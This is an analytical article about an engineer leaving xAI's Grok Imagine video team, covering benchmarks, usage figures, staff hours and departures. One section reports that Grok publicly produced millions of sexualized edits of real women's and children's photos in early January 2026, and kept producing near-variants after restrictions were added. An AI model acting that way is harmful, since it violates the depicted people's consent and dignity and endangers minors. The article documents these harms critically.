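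Grok Imagine 1.0 was less impressive on speed. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 110 seconds per video, compared with 448 for Sora 2 Pro, 89 for Kling 2.5 Turbo and 39 for Vidu Q2. Musk had claimed less than 15 seconds for version 0.9. His figure and the 110-second average may not be comparable, since longer, higher-resolution clips take longer to generate, but they are a reason not to assume that 1.0 was faster.

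Patel's original goal was a state-of-the-art model, and xAI had one by late January, about eight months after he joined. It was at or near the top in quality and cheaper than its best-known rivals. xAI had fallen behind by August 2026, when the later version 1.5 ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, 80 points behind the leader, Seedance 2.0.

### The two usage claims

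LatestLY paraphrases Patel as saying that Grok Imagine generates millions of videos a day and that version 1.0 is the most used video model in the world. xAI published its own figures within two weeks of his post, first in the launch announcement and then at the company meeting in February. *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, covered the meeting.

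| Figure | Source | What it counts | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of videos a day | Patel, as paraphrased by LatestLY | Videos made | Millions |
| 1.245 billion videos in 30 days | xAI's post of 2 February | Videos made | 41.5 million |
| About 50 million videos a day | xAI executives at the February meeting | Videos made | 50 million |
| More than 6 billion images in 30 days | xAI executives at the February meeting | Images made | More than 200 million |

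If xAI's figures are right, "millions" was an understatement. Social Media Today responded to the first figure with "1.245 billion, you say?" All the figures are internal, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

The figure is at least plausible. According to Social Media Today, SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, later told investors that Grok had about 117 million monthly users, or about 11 videos per user per month. Many of those users presumably never made a video, so the rest must have made considerably more, which is easy with a tool that produces short clips on request. The figure counts videos made, not views or users, so someone who runs the same prompt five times and keeps one result adds five to the total.

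The second claim is harder to assess because doing so requires comparable counts for Google's, OpenAI's and the Chinese models. LatestLY gives none, and xAI's launch post didn't repeat the claim. A vendor's page, Cliprise's *Grok Imagine 1.0 Goes Public* (2026), made a slightly weaker claim than Patel's, calling the total "more than most competitors combined". Grok Imagine may well have been first by number of clips, since xAI had put it inside a social network with more than 500 million users and made 0.9 free at launch. A ranking by minutes of video or by paying customers could differ.

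The claim also can't be true of version 1.0, which had been available to developers for two days. As Cliprise points out, people made the 1.245 billion videos with earlier versions, so the claim makes more sense if it refers to Grok Imagine as a whole.

### The abuse of Grok's image editing

The 30 days that xAI counted began in early January, during a wave of abuse of Grok's image tools. Grok's account on X answers questions and alters pictures on request. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a new feature for editing real photos, according to The Independent. Large numbers of people used Grok to alter photos of women and children by removing their clothing, putting them in bikinis or placing them in sexual poses. The account posted the results publicly. Some of the women were well-known musicians, actresses or influencers, and others were ordinary X users.

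Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that date. From 31 December to 8 January, also nine days, it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. These totals come from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X.

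To estimate how many of the images were sexualized, the reporters took 525,000 that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, about an eighth of the total. One AI model picked out the images with women in them, and another judged whether those were sexual. The article links to Grounding DINO, which finds objects in pictures, and to OpenAI's moderation tool, presumably the two models used. People then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper concluded that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million posts, or about 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women.

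The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, made a separate, higher estimate. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok would have produced about 3 million sexualized images in all. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which the center estimated a total of more than 23,000.

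Random error hardly affects the 65 percent figure because the sample is so large. It matters more for the images of children, where a count of 101 is compatible with a true total of about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimates of 1.8 and 3 million differ largely because the two groups counted different things. The newspaper counted only images of women, while the center also counted those of men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear, sexual poses, and fluids meant to look sexual.

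Neither method could establish whether the person in a picture was real or had agreed to it. heise online's *Analyses* called all of the images "deepfakes", meaning realistic fakes of real people, but the data don't establish that. Some users may have edited photos of themselves, though many of the requests concerned other people's photos, and women were publicly asking for the images to come down. Musk sued the center in 2023 over its research on X and lost, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The newspaper's independent count makes it hard to dismiss the center's estimate over this dispute.

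Both estimates cover only the images Grok posted in public, about 490,000 a day. A few weeks later, xAI's executives put Imagine's total output at more than 200 million a day. Outsiders could therefore see perhaps one image in 400, and nobody has published an estimate for the rest.

### What xAI restricted

On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to people who paid for certain premium features, which sharply reduced the number of images. On 14 January it banned everyone, including paying users, from using the account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private. xAI did not respond to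 the newspaper's request for comment.

On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after a post was removed, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

The main tool involved was image editing on X, according to LexisNexis, not the video model that Patel's team had built. The estimates are for still images. The two products overlap, however, because xAI sells image and video generation together as Imagine. Imagine also has a "Spicy" mode for sexual images and videos, which SpaceX later listed among its risks, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. It is unclear which model did the editing and which team was responsible for it. None of the reports connects Patel with the feature.

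### Investigations and lawsuits

By 22 January, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations, and several countries had banned Grok. American lawmakers asked Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company, to remove Grok and X from their app stores. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February, according to *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), a late-April Reuters story carried by The Star.

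In that story, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California were continuing, and that Musk had ignored a legal summons in France that week. SpaceX had warned in a regulatory filing that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries. The reporters couldn't establish whether the warning referred to SpaceX as a whole or only xAI.

In the prospectus for its planned IPO, published on 20 May 2026, SpaceX disclosed several lawsuits over Grok's image generation and editing, as well as US inquiries into explicit images made without consent and sexualized images of children. The company intends to "defend itself vigorously", according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026).

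SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible losses in court. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* attributes only part of that reserve to complaints about Grok's images, and gives the figure as of December, when the wave of images had barely begun. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) attributes the whole reserve to the images.

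In January, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, The Jerusalem Post reported. His denial covered only nudity, while the center's count of children included images of them in underwear, swimwear or sexual poses, so both could be true.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says that months before the scandal he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was failing to put safety first while developing Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (11 June 2026) reports that he sued xAI in a California state court. He alleges that the company wrongfully fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leadership. It is unclear how xAI has responded to the suit.

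Kim's account is one side of an employment dispute. By his own dates, he was gone before version 0.9 came out and three months before X introduced the editing feature, so he can't have seen how xAI reviewed either release. His complaint concerns the Grok chatbot in general, but if a court accepts it, that would show that xAI's managers had heard complaints about safety well before December.

No known account links Patel's departure to the image abuse or to a dispute about safety. LatestLY's report on his exit doesn't mention the scandal. AI CERTs' *xAI Grok Engineer Departure Signals Volatility in Video Strategy* discusses both but relates them only by timing, noting that news of his departure came while regulators were increasing their scrutiny.

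## The post of 30 January 2026 and how it was reported

Patel announced his departure in a long post on X. LatestLY reported it at 3:26 p.m. Indian time on 30 January, and Storyboard18 followed a little over an hour later. The first report appeared just before 2 a.m. in California, where xAI has offices, so Patel may have posted on the evening of 29 January if he was there.

The copy of the post embedded in LatestLY's article contains the first four sentences and breaks off after the three-month goal. The only evidence for the rest is a few phrases that LatestLY quoted and paraphrases in the two articles. Where the articles agree, Patel very likely wrote something to that effect, but details that appear in only one are less certain.

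### What Patel wrote

Patel opens the post with "Recently, I left my role". He writes that he joined "last year" as the first hire for the new team, and that reaching the current Grok Imagine has been a "crazy journey". He uses "I" for joining and leaving, but "we" and "our" for the work. He does not describe himself as the team's leader anywhere in the four-sentence post.

LatestLY quotes Patel's phrases "burning the 3am oil" and "ludicrous speed". The second comes from the film *Spaceballs*, and Musk's car company Tesla had already borrowed it for an acceleration mode. The article also says Patel mentioned first-principles thinking, the xAI motto that Ethan He later used to explain the schedule. Storyboard18 describes a small, tightly knit group that often worked late into the night to meet the three-month deadline.

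LatestLY also puts "war room" in quotation marks in a sentence about xAI's culture. The phrase may be Patel's, but it reads more like the reporter's label, since the sentence introduces his words about the 3 a.m. oil instead of continuing them.

Patel then discussed the two versions, 0.9 and 1.0, and how many people use the tool. Both articles mention millions of videos a day, but they report his larger claim differently. In LatestLY, he claims that 1.0 is the most used video model in the world. Storyboard18 describes Grok Imagine as one of the most widely used features on X and in the Grok app. That is a much smaller claim, because it compares Grok Imagine only with other features of Musk's own products and not with video models from Google, OpenAI and every other maker. Neither article quotes Patel's sentence, but LatestLY's version is more likely to be close to it, because a reporter condensing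 a post has more reason to tone down a claim like that than to invent it.

Patel thanked his colleagues for their support during the late nights, according to Storyboard18, and LatestLY quotes him in its headline as "very grateful". Both articles report that Musk personally reviewed the team's work and gave guidance, which LatestLY calls "direct mentorship". LatestLY places these reviews in late-night meetings and Storyboard18 in early-morning ones. Patel probably meant two or three in the morning, which fits both descriptions and the remark about the 3 a.m. oil.

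Patel ended the post by saying he was proud of what the team had built in a short time and expected his former colleagues to keep delivering "delightful experiences". He said he had already begun a "new adventure" that felt both familiar and different, and promised details later. LatestLY's summary called this a "new, undisclosed venture", which could suggest a startup, but Patel's own phrase could equally describe a job at an established company.

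### How long he stayed

Storyboard18 and AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certifications, both reported that Patel spent nine months at xAI. If he started in May 2025, he had been there for about eight to nine months by 30 January, depending on the day he started. Counting both May and January as full months gives nine.

Patel's time at xAI was probably shorter than a count to 30 January suggests, because that is the date he announced his departure. He wrote that he had left "recently" and had already started something new, so his last day came earlier, perhaps by days or weeks. Eight months is a reasonable estimate. LatestLY's "less than a year" is vaguer but safe.

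The May date is less well supported than its frequent repetition suggests. Patel gives only the year in the embedded sentences. LatestLY states the month without a source, and AI CERTs also uses it but may have copied it from earlier coverage. The reporter could have found it on a professional profile. The Week's *Why is Elon Musk's xAI joining the world models race* (2025) had used LinkedIn that way the previous October, reporting that Patel listed work on Cosmos and then in Deep Imagination Research, a research group at Nvidia.

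In October 2025 the Financial Times dated Patel's hiring only to "over the summer", and a start on 1 June would reduce his maximum time at xAI to just under eight months. But the newspaper used that phrase for two hires, and the other, He, did arrive around the middle of the year. May remains the better date for Patel because it is more specific and fits his description of himself as the first hire.

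Storyboard18's headline mistakenly has Patel leaving "nine months after building Grok Imagine". The article correctly counts the nine months from when he joined. Version 0.9 of Grok Imagine had come out less than four months before the post.

### What the coverage added

Storyboard18's article contains no direct quotations. It credits both the post and a report by Moneycontrol, an Indian financial news site, without distinguishing which details came from which. A detail that appears only in Storyboard18 could therefore come from Patel, Moneycontrol's reporter or Storyboard18's own rewriting.

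This matters most for the description of Patel's time at xAI as "marked by long workdays and sustained pressure to deliver results at speed", which Storyboard18 presents as something he stated. "Long workdays" is a fair summary, since he wrote about working until 3 a.m., but "sustained pressure" is an interpretation. A three-month deadline does put people under pressure, but the phrases that LatestLY quotes from the same post are cheerful, and "ludicrous speed" sounds like a boast. Storyboard18 also reports that Patel called the early phase "exhausting but highly focused". If he did use the word "exhausting", it would be the closest the post comes to a complaint, and it would apply only to the first few months.

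AI CERTs went further, writing that Patel's words praised the team "yet signal possible burnout pressures", though the only words of his it quotes are "crazy journey". It also cites unnamed "industry analysts" who saw the short stay as evidence of how demanding xAI was. Coverage of the post thus went from late nights to pressure to burnout, moving further each time from anything Patel is known to have written.

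LatestLY added that the exit was part of a "pattern" of intense, short stints at Musk's companies, but gave no example. It also wrote that the video team was now in a "transition phase" and called the departure a resignation. That is a reasonable inference, since Patel had already started his next job, but he wrote only that he had left.

| Claim | Where it appears | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patel was the first hire on a new video team | Both news reports | His own words |
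| The team worked until around 3 a.m. | LatestLY | A short quotation from the post |
| "Long workdays and sustained pressure" | Storyboard18 | Paraphrase of the post or of Moneycontrol |
| The early phase was "exhausting" | Storyboard18 | Paraphrase of the post or of Moneycontrol |
| Patel joined in May 2025 | LatestLY, AI CERTs | No stated source |
| Patel led the development of Grok Imagine | LatestLY | No stated source |
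| The post hints at burnout | AI CERTs | The site's own reading |

NewsBytes, which also covered the exit, called Patel the creator of Grok Imagine. It also mentioned xAI's plans for world models and games, probably because of the October Financial Times story that first linked him to them. NewsBytes added that xAI's staff also work for X, which resembles a point in *xAI's Dual-Role Conflict Risks*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra. Neither outlet reports Patel discussing any of this in his post.

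### What Patel left out

Storyboard18 notes that Patel gave no reason for leaving. Neither news report says he criticized xAI, Musk or how the company handled Grok's image tools, which had been in the news all month.

His silence is weak evidence in either direction. People who leave a company tend to write warm farewells whatever they think of it. They may need a reference or want to hire a former colleague, and at a startup they often still own shares. A post like Patel's is what one would expect from either an engineer who had enjoyed the work and received a better offer or one who was tired of 3 a.m. reviews and too polite to say so. He already had something new to go to, but that doesn't show which he was, since either would need a next job.

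The post's tone counts against the strongest readings of it. Patel thanked Musk for his guidance and predicted more delightful experiences from the team, which he would probably not have done if he had wanted to warn others about xAI. If he had a grievance, he left it out of the post.

### Who led Grok Imagine

LatestLY is the main source for the idea that Patel was in charge. It writes that he "led the rapid creation of Grok Imagine" and that the team worked "under Patel's leadership". Sharma's shorter article for the same outlet, *xAI Video Generation 1st Hire Zeehsan Patel Resigns*, puts the claim in the headline, but its text repeats the longer article's opening summary paragraph, including the misspelled first name. The two pages are therefore one piece of evidence. AI CERTs implied something similar when it listed Patel under "leadership turnover", next to a founding engineer and a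 former head of infrastructure.

The reporters may have inferred this from "first hire". The phrase describes only the order of recruitment, though the first person on a new team at a startup often does end up running it. Somebody at xAI had to decide to start a video team and hire Patel for it, and that person could have kept control. xAI could also have moved existing employees onto the team, since it already had the builders of its image model and, presumably, staff from Hotshot. They would not count as hires, so Patel could have been the team's first hire without being its first member.

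LatestLY also calls him "a key member of the technical staff". The phrase probably comes from his job title, since "member of technical staff" is a standard title at xAI and similar companies. If so, it doesn't indicate his rank, because engineers with very different amounts of responsibility hold that title. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, a job advertisement for the main Grok product, describes a "flat organizational structure" in which all employees are expected to do hands-on work and leadership goes to "those who show initiative and consistently deliver excellence".

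Such a structure makes Patel's role harder to reconstruct, because a recent student could run a project at xAI without having a title that reflected it. Patel was a recent student if he joined more or less straight from the internship listed on his NVIDIA author page. The structure also meant that arriving first gave him no formal authority over engineers who arrived later, including He, whom The Week describes as a former staff engineer on Cosmos.

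By June 2026, Latent Space was describing a different person as the lead. It introduced its interview with He as a conversation with "the guy who led it", and wrote that he had joined xAI and "built Grok Imagine in 3 months". The episode's title ends with "xAI Grok Imagine Lead" in one podcast feed, but the title on the podcast's own site lacks the word "Lead". The hosts may have removed the word after somebody objected, or the two titles may have differed from the start.

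He was more modest in the interview itself, where he credited 0.9 to "a few engineers". After that release he moved from training the model to refining it, working on extending videos and generating them from reference material. He compared the reference work to "cameo", the feature in OpenAI's Sora that puts a real person into a generated clip. The only team he said he led was the later world-model group.

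Guodong Zhang, an xAI co-founder, objected that month to the descriptions of He as the lead, writing that Haotian Liu had mostly driven Grok Imagine. Zhang named several other contributors, but not Patel, and added that many more people had been involved.

Zhang was in a good position to know who made the decisions and who did the work. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that he oversaw the company's image generation product until he left in March. That description was published three months before the argument over credit, so the argument can't have influenced it. By June he was no longer speaking for the company. The same report says that Liu worked closely with him. A manager knows most about the people he works with every day and may underrate the others.

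Zhang's account is also broader than Patel's, since Grok Imagine covers images as well as videos and Patel was hired for video generation. Liu could have driven the product as a whole while Patel, He and others built its video model, or Liu may have driven the video work too. Zhang's statement is consistent with either, because "driving" a project can mean setting its direction, writing the most important code or pushing everyone else to finish.

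Patel's absence from the list weakens LatestLY's account that he led the development of Grok Imagine. If he had, a co-founder who had overseen the product would be unlikely to give most of the credit to someone else and leave Patel out. LatestLY offers no source that could outweigh this.

The omission is much weaker evidence about whether Patel contributed a lot. Zhang was correcting a claim about He, nearly five months after Patel's announcement, and nobody in that exchange was arguing over Patel's share. Zhang also said that his list was incomplete. A person writing such a reply names whoever comes to mind first, which favors recent colleagues over someone who left in January. An engineer who set up the training code in the first weeks could easily be left off such a list, even if everything later depended on that code.

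Research papers often help show who did what, as Nvidia's NeMo paper does with its list of contributors, but xAI appears to have published nothing comparable for Grok Imagine. Based on the accounts from Bloomberg and Zhang, it is most likely that Zhang oversaw the product, Liu was its main driver, and Patel and He were among the small group of engineers who built the first video model. How much of that model was Patel's work is unknown.

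## What other xAI staff said about hours and deadlines

Others who worked at xAI describe the same hurry and close attention from Musk that Patel wrote about. Almost none say how many hours they worked, and the only precise figure comes from the company's finance chief.

### Ethan He's account

Ethan He's account is the most useful because he worked on the same video model as Patel in the same months. He had already left xAI when he spoke to Latent Space in June 2026. He said the early period, when little was scheduled beyond a daily check-in, was "pretty fun at that time".

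Later in the interview, Ethan He called the work "quite stressful", but he was agreeing with the hosts, who had raised the subject. Swyx had suggested that a researcher in that job always feels he should be trying every idea. Vibhu added that the experiments use thousands of GPUs that colleagues could have had, and both joked about having "daddy Elon" as a boss. That kind of stress comes from being responsible for expensive machines, and it could affect someone who works regular hours.

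Ethan He also said that the job is a marathon, so people have to look after their health and keep a regular schedule. Vibhu found that hard to reconcile with how fast the project had gone. It's unclear whether the team kept a regular schedule in 2025, because Ethan He may have learned the lesson by not keeping one. His account supports Patel's on the short deadline, the pressure and Musk's "very hands-on" style, but he doesn't mention working at night, so it doesn't support Patel's on the 3 a.m. work.

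The interview was friendly, and Ethan He had not yet announced his next job, so he had little reason to criticize xAI. He said he left to do research, mostly on language models, that he couldn't do there, and because a company's priorities can change very fast, but he didn't mention hours.

### Hours at xAI and its rivals

Mike Liberatore, xAI's former chief financial officer, described his working hours in a LinkedIn post: "102 days – 7 days per week in the office; 120+ hours per week". The Irish Times' *Elon Musk hit by exodus of senior staff over burnout and politics* (2025) quotes the post. The article is a reprint from the Financial Times, based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees of Musk's companies.

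A 120-hour week is just over 17 hours a day. Over 102 days, that is about 1,750 hours, or almost 44 weeks of 40 hours. Liberatore may have rounded up, or counted all the time he spent in the building. He left within a week of xAI's general counsel, Robert Keele, who left in early August 2025, so his 102 days mostly overlapped with Patel's first three months.

Liberatore ran the company's finances, however, so his hours are weak evidence of the video engineers' hours. People with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that he had clashed with Musk's inner circle over corporate structure and tough financial targets. He then moved to OpenAI. His post ends with "I love working hard", which could be pride, a dig at his former employer, or both. Keele, who announced his exit with an AI-generated video of a screaming lawyer shoveling molten coal, was more direct, writing of his two toddlers,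 "I don't get to see them enough."

No record of the video team's hours appears to be public. In his remark about 3 a.m., Patel didn't say how often the team worked that late or when people came in the next day. A workday that ends at 3 a.m. is 15 hours long if it starts at noon and 18 if it starts at 9 a.m.

Long hours are also common at xAI's competitors. IT之家's *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a BBC report, quotes a former OpenAI technical employee who worked at least 70 hours a week, with weekend shifts, "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports even longer weeks during major development pushes.

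| Who | Where and when | Reported hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Liberatore, chief financial officer | xAI, 102 days in 2025 | More than 120 |
| Unnamed former technical employee | OpenAI, until 2025 | At least 70 |
| The same person | Another AI startup, afterwards | 50 to 60, outside busy periods |
| Some employees | OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in August 2026 | More than 90, for weeks at a time |

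The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic may all come from the same BBC report, and every number in the table is someone's own estimate. The OpenAI employee is probably the best comparison for Patel because both did technical work at a leading AI company. The video team's late nights were normal for the industry if it worked similar hours, but xAI was extreme even by that standard if the engineers worked anything like Liberatore's hours.

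The same employee said people came in on a Saturday or Sunday to catch up or to make sure nothing had gone wrong with the systems. A training run continues day and night. If it crashes at midnight and nobody notices until 9 a.m., the GPUs sit idle for nine hours, which matters a great deal when the whole project is supposed to take three months.

### Greg Yang's health

Greg Yang, an xAI co-founder, stepped down on 20 January 2026, ten days before Patel's post, after being diagnosed with Lyme disease. Yang wrote on X that he had probably caught it long before, but that the symptoms weren't noticeable until he "pushed [himself] hard building xAI" and weakened his immune system, according to Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). He sometimes slept 12 hours a day without recovering, according to IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), which cites a Business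 Insider article.

This is Yang's own explanation of his illness. He knows how hard he worked, but he can't know whether the symptoms would have appeared anyway. He also says that he pushed himself, which isn't quite the same as saying that xAI pushed him. A co-founder has more say over his hours than a new engineer, and usually far more money at stake. Yang stayed on as an informal adviser, so he had some reason to avoid blaming the company. Because he mentioned the strain anyway, his statement is stronger evidence of overwork than a cheerful farewell would be.

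The same article describes a similar exit at the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab. It reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder, gave up her post because of long-term stress and health problems, and told colleagues she could no longer keep up with a startup's pace. Yang's case is therefore weak evidence that xAI was worse than its rivals, though it does show that at least one senior person there thought the work had harmed him.

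### Sulaiman Ghori's interview

Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer who had been at xAI for less than a year, talked about the company on the podcast *Relentless* in January 2026. He still worked there at the time, which gave him reasons to make the company sound exciting.

As one example of xAI's speed, Ghori said the lease for the land under Colossus, the supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, was technically temporary because that was the fastest way to get permits and start building. The local government had granted an exception of a kind meant for carnivals, according to Briefly's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk from the engineer*, a page of excerpts from Business Insider.

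xAI got its building sooner by accepting the legal risk that its temporary lease might not become permanent, rather than by having people work late. Ghori assumed that the lease would become permanent at some point.

Days after the interview, he was no longer at xAI. *Engineer at Elon Musk's xAI Departs After Spilling the Beans* puts the word "left" in quotation marks and mentions speculation that xAI fired him for being too open. The cause of his departure isn't known. The timing makes a connection to the interview plausible, but Yang and Patel also left that month, so it could be a coincidence.

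Whichever explanation is right, Ghori's exit isn't evidence about hours, but it may matter more for how to read Patel's post, which appeared at the end of the same month. Anyone leaving xAI then had seen a colleague speak freely and be gone within days. Even if Ghori's remarks and his exit were unrelated, that would make most people choose their words carefully.

### Staff who praised the pace

A week after Patel's post, Shayan Salehian announced that he was leaving after more than seven years at Twitter, X and xAI, where he had worked on product infrastructure and model behavior. He called the team "incredibly hardcore and talented, shipping at a pace that shouldn't be possible", in a post quoted in TechCrunch's *Senior engineers, including co-founders, exit xAI amid controversy*. Working with Musk had taught him "obsessive attention to detail" and "maniacal urgency", according to AIChief's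 *Controversy sparks xAI’s senior engineer, co-founder exodus*.

Salehian meant all of this as praise, but he was leaving to start something new. A founder who hopes to hire "hardcore" engineers or raise money benefits from having worked somewhere famous for speed. The praise may be sincere, but this incentive is a reason to discount it.

The day before, another engineer, Ayush Jaiswal, wrote more plainly that it was his last week at xAI and that he would take a few months to "spend time with family & tinker with AI". He doesn't complain about anything, but his plan fits exhaustion better than Salehian's does, because someone tired of long hours would want a few months off. One farewell that TechCrunch quotes gives a reason unrelated to workload: all AI labs are building the same thing "and it's boring".

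Uday Ruddarraju oversaw infrastructure engineering at X and xAI, the work that machines like Colossus depend on, until OpenAI hired him in 2025. The Irish Times describes him and a colleague, Michael Dalton, as poached. Long hours seem an unlikely reason for his move, or for Liberatore's, because OpenAI also has a reputation for long weeks. Better pay, a different boss or more interesting work would be more likely explanations.

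### Musk's case for speed

"What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk said at the company meeting of 11 February 2026, less than two weeks after Patel's post, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He added, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader." The argument is that a company that starts behind can still win if it improves faster than its rivals for long enough.

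Musk had just reorganized xAI "to improve speed of execution", which he said "required parting ways with some people". Gairola (2026) notes in *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization* that he didn't say how many people were affected or whether they had left voluntarily. If he dismissed them, they lost their jobs because of the push for speed, whether or not they minded the hours.

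In Business Insider's *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*, staff say that over six months Musk ran a huge group chat that was active at all hours, moved engineers between projects and set up "war rooms" to speed up development. One person called it a constant "fire drill". The article puts "war rooms" in quotation marks, so people at xAI seem to have used the phrase, which makes it a little more likely that LatestLY took it from Patel's post.

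Business Insider's sources include current employees, whose anonymity lets them speak more freely but makes their accounts harder for readers to judge. The article describes events of 2 February 2026, so the six months it refers to can't have begun before August 2025. That period may include the later part of Patel's time at xAI, but not the first three months, when he had his original deadline. The article also reports that engineers in Palo Alto cheered that day at the news that SpaceX would buy xAI. Several of the same people could have been tired as well as proud of the company and hopeful about their shares.

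### Whether the pace helped or drove people out

The video model is the best argument that the pace worked, since a small team had it at or near the top of the rankings about eight months after Patel arrived. But Ethan He credits the speed to things like strong infrastructure and his experience from Cosmos, none of which requires working until 3 a.m. Long hours may have helped the team use its computing power fully, but they couldn't have made a training run finish sooner or human labelers work faster.

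Musk has criticized the results at xAI as a whole. In March 2026 he wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding from its foundations, Bloomberg Law reported. That August he told the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind", according to Pearl (2026). *Not ‘Used to Losing’* takes this from a report in The Information, which cited five unnamed insiders. xAI's weakness in coding suggests that working fast wasn't enough to make it the leader Musk had promised in February it would become, though it doesn't prove that the video team's approach was wrong.

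There is also decent evidence that the workload contributed to people leaving. The Irish Times found a rise in burnout among those who quit Musk's companies, alongside disillusionment with his politics, mass layoffs and changes of strategy. eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* blames the turnover at xAI on very heavy workloads, compulsory office attendance and lucrative offers from rivals. These causes are hard to separate, because a tired engineer who gets a much better offer may not know which of the two decided the matter.

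High turnover alone doesn't show why people left. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) notes that AI researchers change jobs often, but calls the scale of the exits at xAI unusual and their exact reasons unclear. Wayt, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, counts more than 50 researchers and engineers who left after the SpaceX purchase in February, a total that includes layoffs, firings and resignations. Some moved to Thinking Machines, whose pace Weng could no longer keep up with.

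Better evidence would start with each team's hours, perhaps from office entry records, and resignation dates. If the teams with the longest weeks lost the most people, even after allowing for pay and outside offers, the workload would be a likely cause. Confidential exit interviews would also help, as would a survey of those who stayed, because the people who leave may have worked no harder than the rest. To find out whether the hours helped xAI ship faster, researchers would need to compare teams with similar staff, computing power and tasks but different schedules. xAI could do some of this with its own records, though it has little reason to publish the results.

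Farewell posts can't replace such data, because people who leave a job usually have reasons to be polite. Those leaving xAI also usually post on a social network that Musk owns, and The Irish Times reports that few people who leave his companies criticize him because they fear retribution. Some may also want to protect the value of their shares. That may not have applied to Patel, who stayed about eight months, since startup employees commonly earn their first shares only after a year, but xAI's terms could have been more generous.

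## The video team after Patel, February to December 2026

Patel left a team that had just reached the top of the video rankings. Less than ten months later, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, laid off most of the team.

### The weeks around the SpaceX purchase

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, three days after Patel's post. The all-share deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The deal included the social network X. Reporters have since used several names for the AI business, including SpaceXAI and the SpaceX Super Intelligence group, but many still call it xAI.

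A week after the purchase, two co-founders announced within about a day of each other that they were leaving. Tony Wu had led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba had led research and safety. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) dates the announcements to Monday and Tuesday, 9 and 10 February, while Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI* dates both a day later. Time zones probably explain the difference, since a late-evening post in California carries the next day's date in New York or London.

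Using public posts, Nolan also counted at least six other researchers who had left in the previous few weeks. She names Hang Gao, a member of the technical staff. The count may include Patel, whose post appeared twelve days before her article. Field (2026), in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, also describes a number of staff announcing their exits on X that week.

The co-founders gave little explanation in their farewells. Wu wrote that it was time for his next chapter and that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains", which sounds like he was planning a startup. Ba thanked Musk and said he would remain a friend of the team. He wanted to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a play on how neural networks learn, meaning that he wanted to rethink his direction. Ba also predicted that self-improving AI systems would probably be running within a year, according to The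 Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). If he believed that, it was an odd time to leave a leading lab, and his post doesn't explain the timing. Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, notes that both men spoke well of their time at the company.

| Announced or reported, 2026 | Who | Work at xAI | Reason given |
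|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Greg Yang | Co-founder | Lyme disease |
| 30 January | Zeeshan Patel | First hire on the video team | None |
| 9 or 10 February | Tony Wu | Co-founder, led reasoning | "Next chapter" |
| 10 or 11 February | Jimmy Ba | Co-founder, led research and safety | To rethink his direction |
| Late February | Toby Pohlen | Co-founder, led Macrohard | None known |
| 12 March | Guodong Zhang | Co-founder, oversaw image generation | None known |
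| By 13 March | Haotian Liu | Worked closely with Zhang | None known |
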